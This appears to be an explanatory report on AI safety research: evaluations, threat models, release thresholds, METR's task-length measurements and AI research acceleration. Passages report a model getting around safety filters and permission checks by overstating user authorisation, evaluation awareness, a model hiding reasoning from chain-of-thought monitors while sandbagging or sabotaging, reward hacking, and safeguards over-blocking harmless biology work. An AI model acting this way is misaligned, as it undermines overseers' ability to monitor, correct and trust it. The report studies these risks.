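# Concrete technical research on AI risk, and how its research agendas are prioritised

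## What is uncertain about advanced AI, and how research can reduce it

Technical AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and what engineers can do to prevent it. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the work is measurement and experiment, because developers don't write a language model's behaviour by hand and have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

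A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To run the model as an agent, a developer connects it to tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary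 software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Such agents browse the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision.

At every stage, the developer chooses the data and the scoring, and the model's behaviour results from that process. Developers can inspect the model's weights, but these are just numbers. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of them by studying the model's internal computation, but developers still learn about a model mostly by testing it.

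### Capability, propensity and whether safety methods carry over

The most basic uncertainty is about what a system can do. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with its stricter biological safeguards switched on because it could not rule out that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had no definitive evidence of this. Capability evaluations test the most a model can do, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it make several attempts and keeping the best, though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated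 the model (Anthropic, 2026). A model can also do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, although even that version sometimes refused.

A high score can also mislead if the test has poor validity, meaning that it doesn't measure well what it is meant to measure. For example, Anthropic has a biology test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten target pathogens. But the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would yield no functional virus. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores mean much in a real laboratory and plans to retire the test.

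Propensity evaluations test what a model does when it has a choice, which is a separate matter from what it can do. While staff were using Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic's monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Rates this low are hard to measure. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a test of 1,000 scenarios will miss it about nine times in ten, and an agent in wide use produces far more than 10,000 outputs. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness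 may be more common than the company believes.

It is also uncertain whether a safety method that works today will work on a stronger system. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitoring software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this method works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating material there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However,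 these results may not be wholly independent of the monitoring problem, since any flag that depends on reading the chain of thought becomes less informative as the chain of thought does.

Researchers often group questions about AI behaviour under "alignment", a word with several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three. An AI system may count as aligned because it reliably does the tasks people give it, because its use does not worsen harmful social trends, or because it does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject, the most extreme being loss of human control. Research on catastrophic risk mostly concerns the third, though its experiments have to use stand-ins that researchers can observe in present models. Reducing a model's false statements is clearly progress in the first sense, but someone worried about loss of control may object that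 it also makes the model more competent, and so better able to evade oversight.

### From a threat model to a release decision

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what causes it. AI companies use threat models to set thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic describes its own policy as based on "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is an example of how test findings are used to make decisions.

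In the threat model, a well-funded team with competent staff wants to develop a new weapon but lacks the expertise of a world-leading specialist, which few people have. An AI model could supply that expertise, and it crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can functionally substitute for the specialist from design through deployment. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely.

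Anthropic had specialists in biological and chemical defence try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, because a biology quiz would be a poor measure of how much the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

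Another exercise used a defensive problem, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The pathologist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a finding that the model cannot replace experts. However, five teams is a very small sample, and a plant pathologist is not necessarily one of the few people the threshold refers to. The plant pathologists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had failed to mention.

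Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, frequent overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it relies heavily on expert opinion, and the chemists' ratings show how widely experts can disagree.

Anthropic added safeguards that a strict if-then reading does not require for a model below the threshold, and it released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser restrictions, and is available only to vetted people and organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the company's November models.

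Such caution can also block legitimate work. When the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards passed risky queries to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology. A better test could have changed the decision in either direction, by exposing a danger or by sparing legitimate biologists the inconvenience, which is roughly what researchers mean by the value of information.

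Sometimes the evidence leads a developer to conclude that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach its Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies, and requiring an alignment evaluation that could block its use even inside the company.

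### How the research became concrete

In 2014 there was nothing comparable to test. On 23 December of that year MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a programme of almost entirely theoretical work. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI more intelligent than people. In the agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They set out six topics:

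- how an agent can learn about a world that it is itself part of;
- what makes one available action better than another;
- how to reason about logical facts without the computing power to settle them;
- how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself;
- how to build an agent that accepts correction;
- how an agent could learn what people value.

One of the smaller problems, for example, is to write down preferences that lead an agent to shut down when a person presses its shutdown button, without also giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Soares and Fallenstein knew of only partial solutions.

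They argued for starting with theory by analogy with chess. No practical program searches the full tree of possible games, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a program's shortcuts without first understanding the search they approximate. Testing alone would not be enough, they argued, because a capable system may find strategies its designers never imagined. In one experiment they cited, an evolutionary algorithm set to produce an oscillator instead turned circuit-board tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They also thought it "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning real smarter-than-human systems without working designs for them.

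The subject reached a much wider group of researchers a few weeks later. On 11 January, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced that leading figures from industry and academia had backed research on making AI robust and beneficial. The signatories of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind and several MIRI researchers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the priorities in a document of the same title, which covers topics from labour markets and autonomous weapons to computer science. Its technical part covers verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (whether meeting them gives the behaviour people wanted), security against tampering, and human control once the system is running.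 "Validity" here is a property of a system's specification, not of a measurement as it is in testing. Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can follow its instructions by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the subject closer to everyday machine learning. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or other implementation errors. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this purpose and tended to become speculative. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and illustrated five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

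| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because asking about every object would take too long |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

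*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes approaches to each problem and examines their flaws. To limit a robot's side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the distance d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>) between the present state of the environment, s<sub>i</sub>, and its initial state, s<sub>0</sub>. But this would give the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. This works better, but doing nothing can be dangerous if, for instance, the robot is carrying a heavy box.

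Researchers can now study real systems instead of the fictional robot. They can compare a model with its predecessor, remove its safeguards, run it through tens of thousands of simulated tasks and examine its internal computation. The research agendas of 2025 and 2026 assume this work is possible, and the field has grown accordingly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 2,874 papers purely on AI safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Part of Soares and Fallenstein's argument still holds, because an experiment can only use a model that already exists, and Anthropic itself warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

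## Measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete

Measurements of existing models can still show how fast their abilities are changing. The best-known comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's researchers rate an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

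Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) had become hard to interpret. Designers often choose problems that current models fail, and scores then rise until the best models solve nearly everything, which researchers call saturation. A saturated benchmark can't separate a good model from a better one, and nobody can say how 90% on the old test compares with 30% on its replacement. Human working time gives a single scale for models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and today's agents.

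The measure is also relevant to threat models. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system carrying out a long project by itself, such as developing a weapon or copying itself beyond human control. An agent that can only manage ten-minute tasks is unlikely to complete such a project.

### From timed tasks to a single number

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. Every task has written instructions, any files the work requires, and a program that scores the result automatically.

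| Time a person needs | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

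METR then pays professionals in the relevant field, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while it times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. Where METR has no reliable timings, sometimes because nobody finished the task, an expert or a member of staff estimates the length.

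To test an agent, METR staff first connect the model to suitable tools and work on drawing out its abilities with a small practice set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then run the agent several times on each main task and score each run as pass or fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent passes without doing the task as intended, and check that the limit on how much text the agent could use was high enough. The process takes at least one or two weeks for each model.

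An agent usually passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. METR summarises this pattern by fitting a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios matter, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20 hours. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR fits h and b by finding the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

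Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than 60 minutes, so the difference between the logarithms is 2. Multiplying by b gives 1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and P is 1/1.30, or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so the difference is −2 and P is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8. This requires the exponential to equal 1/4, so t is about 2.3 halvings below 60 minutes, or roughly 12 minutes.

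The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in real models. Someone who needs dependable work from an agent should therefore give it tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the estimate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A series of short,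 separate tasks doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 models released since 2019. The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to better reliability and recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

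In January 2026, METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although this figure still relied on the older estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

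AI agents nearly saturated the new test within weeks. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. She reported that it could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She therefore thought it "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

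Here are some of METR's estimates. Those for the first five models predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
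| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the confidence intervals by randomly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts many times, refitting the curve each time, and recording how much the horizon changes. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because of saturation. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last point on the original chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

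Saturation also made METR more dependent on the companies it was assessing. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a third tested conceptual reasoning.

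*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's measurements. The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year.

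A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the recent pace seems to have continued. It is much faster than the trend Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 167-hour month requires about two doublings. At the current rate, agents would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

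Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR's ratings on these tasks rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being good enough to use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

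These tasks matter because they resemble parts of AI research that a program can't easily check. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and noticing how the measurement could mislead. An agent that writes excellent code to someone else's specification may still be bad at designing evaluations, so a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that AI systems could run a research programme. METR had looked at the wider question two weeks earlier in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

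The difference between the two kinds of task may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. A program can also check the answers to nearly all of METR's original tasks, because METR needed to score thousands of runs automatically. The original test may therefore favour the skills that developers find easiest to train. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended work was no surprise, and welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations.

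### How much weight the figures can bear

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the growth rate. If METR's contractors all worked at half the speed of a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up without changing its slope.

The human times contain large errors. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of all 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In a technical note on its modelling, METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four.

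Random errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If many tasks really take about eight hours and METR's estimates scatter widely around that, the tasks listed at 20 or 30 hours will include many overestimates. An agent that passes them gets too much credit. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

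Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, and those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. In late November the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

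ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the error would grow with task length. This bias could change the slope, most likely by making progress look slower than it is. Outsiders can't check this unless METR releases more data about its contractors.

The choice of curve also affects the estimate. In an example from METR's note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The real results included a few failures on trivial tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently and so cross 50% at a longer task length. The mistake that METR corrected in March had a similar cause, since a penalty in the fitting procedure had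 made all the curves too shallow.

Including or excluding a handful of long tasks can also change a leading model's horizon by hours. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and models might have seen them in training. When METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on five public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, which require a kind of optimisation the model is good at, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate.

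Cheating also makes the level harder to measure. If METR counts a reward hack as a pass, it credits the agent with work it didn't do, but if it counts the hack as a failure, it may underestimate an agent that could have done the work honestly. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them. Their decisions matter most for the strongest models, because each long task strongly affects those models' horizons.

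Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the more basic assumption that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans take increases. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models. The assumption holds fairly well over most of the range, but 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, their horizon estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

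Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the method doesn't build it in, because the fitting procedure doesn't use the models' release dates. They also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's chart seems to track a real increase in ability even where the conversion into human time is unreliable. However, they warn that the roughly straight relationship may not continue beyond 30 hours, a range that includes many of the tasks METR has just added.

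The doubling time is also more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to errors in timing them. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose. The choice of period makes an even bigger difference. Still, all of METR's estimates of the doubling time lie between about three and seven months, and none of the reanalyses suggests that growth has stopped or become linear. This is good enough for planning ahead, but a company deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know that model's time horizon, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower end.

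It's less certain that the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintain it, because the contractors didn't know the code. So a horizon of several hours may correspond to well under an hour of work for someone who knows the project.

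In other fields, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. But the method doesn't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time predicted AI success poorly when METR applied the method to video understanding, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Data from AI companies have sharpened this disagreement. In the week of METR's November update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations start from a general index of AI capability, so they aren't METR's own measurements, and the companies'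 tasks are of a different kind. Much of the gap could come from the messiness and missing context that Kwa and colleagues had described.

A constant gap between ability at METR's tasks and ability at real work would not affect the growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, ability at real work is doubling more slowly than ability at METR's tasks. In 2025, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at similar rates on their messier and tidier tasks, though even the messier ones were scored automatically. A few months of figures from one company are too little to establish whether the gap is widening. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

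## Measuring how far AI can do AI research

METR's tests of research judgement matter largely because AI companies already hand over much of their own research and engineering to AI. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including work on their own successors. Full automation would produce a system that could design and develop its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls this recursive self-improvement and acknowledges that the company has not yet achieved it.

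Forecasts and safety plans depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the present rate, and the safeguards against it will take three years to develop. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but not of safety research, the capability arrives in two years, a year before the safeguards. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict a much larger effect, with many years of progress compressed into months.

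Faster progress could also produce defences sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the outcome depends partly on which capabilities arrive first and on whether institutions can keep up. They also worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

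### What the companies measure

The amount of code produced is the easiest thing to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In February, Anthropic relied partly on such a survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about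 Claude Opus 4.6, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

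The main public evidence in the assessment is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure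 near 1.3 or near 3.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, as someone could from the public models alone.

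It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted it along with most of the key evidence. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

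The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July sets a threshold that is reached when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

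METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. No available measurement can distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from a threshold of 2, so "not yet by a factor of 2" is a poor summary of the result, and Anthropic's decision depends on how cautiously it treats a borderline estimate.

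Google DeepMind has its own thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary published with the model, lists both as not reached.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker definition than Anthropic's, in which AI does the whole job by itself. The remark and the model card can both be true, since AI could help researchers a great deal without reaching either threshold.

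### Experiments with people

A randomised trial can show directly what would have happened without AI, which company data can't. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, randomly deciding which of their tasks they could do with AI tools. The tools made the developers about 20% slower. The result surprised many people at the time, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it describes the tools of early 2025.

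METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the data, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Some participants held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up.

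Timing tasks also became difficult, because some developers now ran several agents at once. If someone spends an hour supervising four agents on four tasks, it is unclear how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that the newer models were speeding developers up, probably by more than the raw data indicated.

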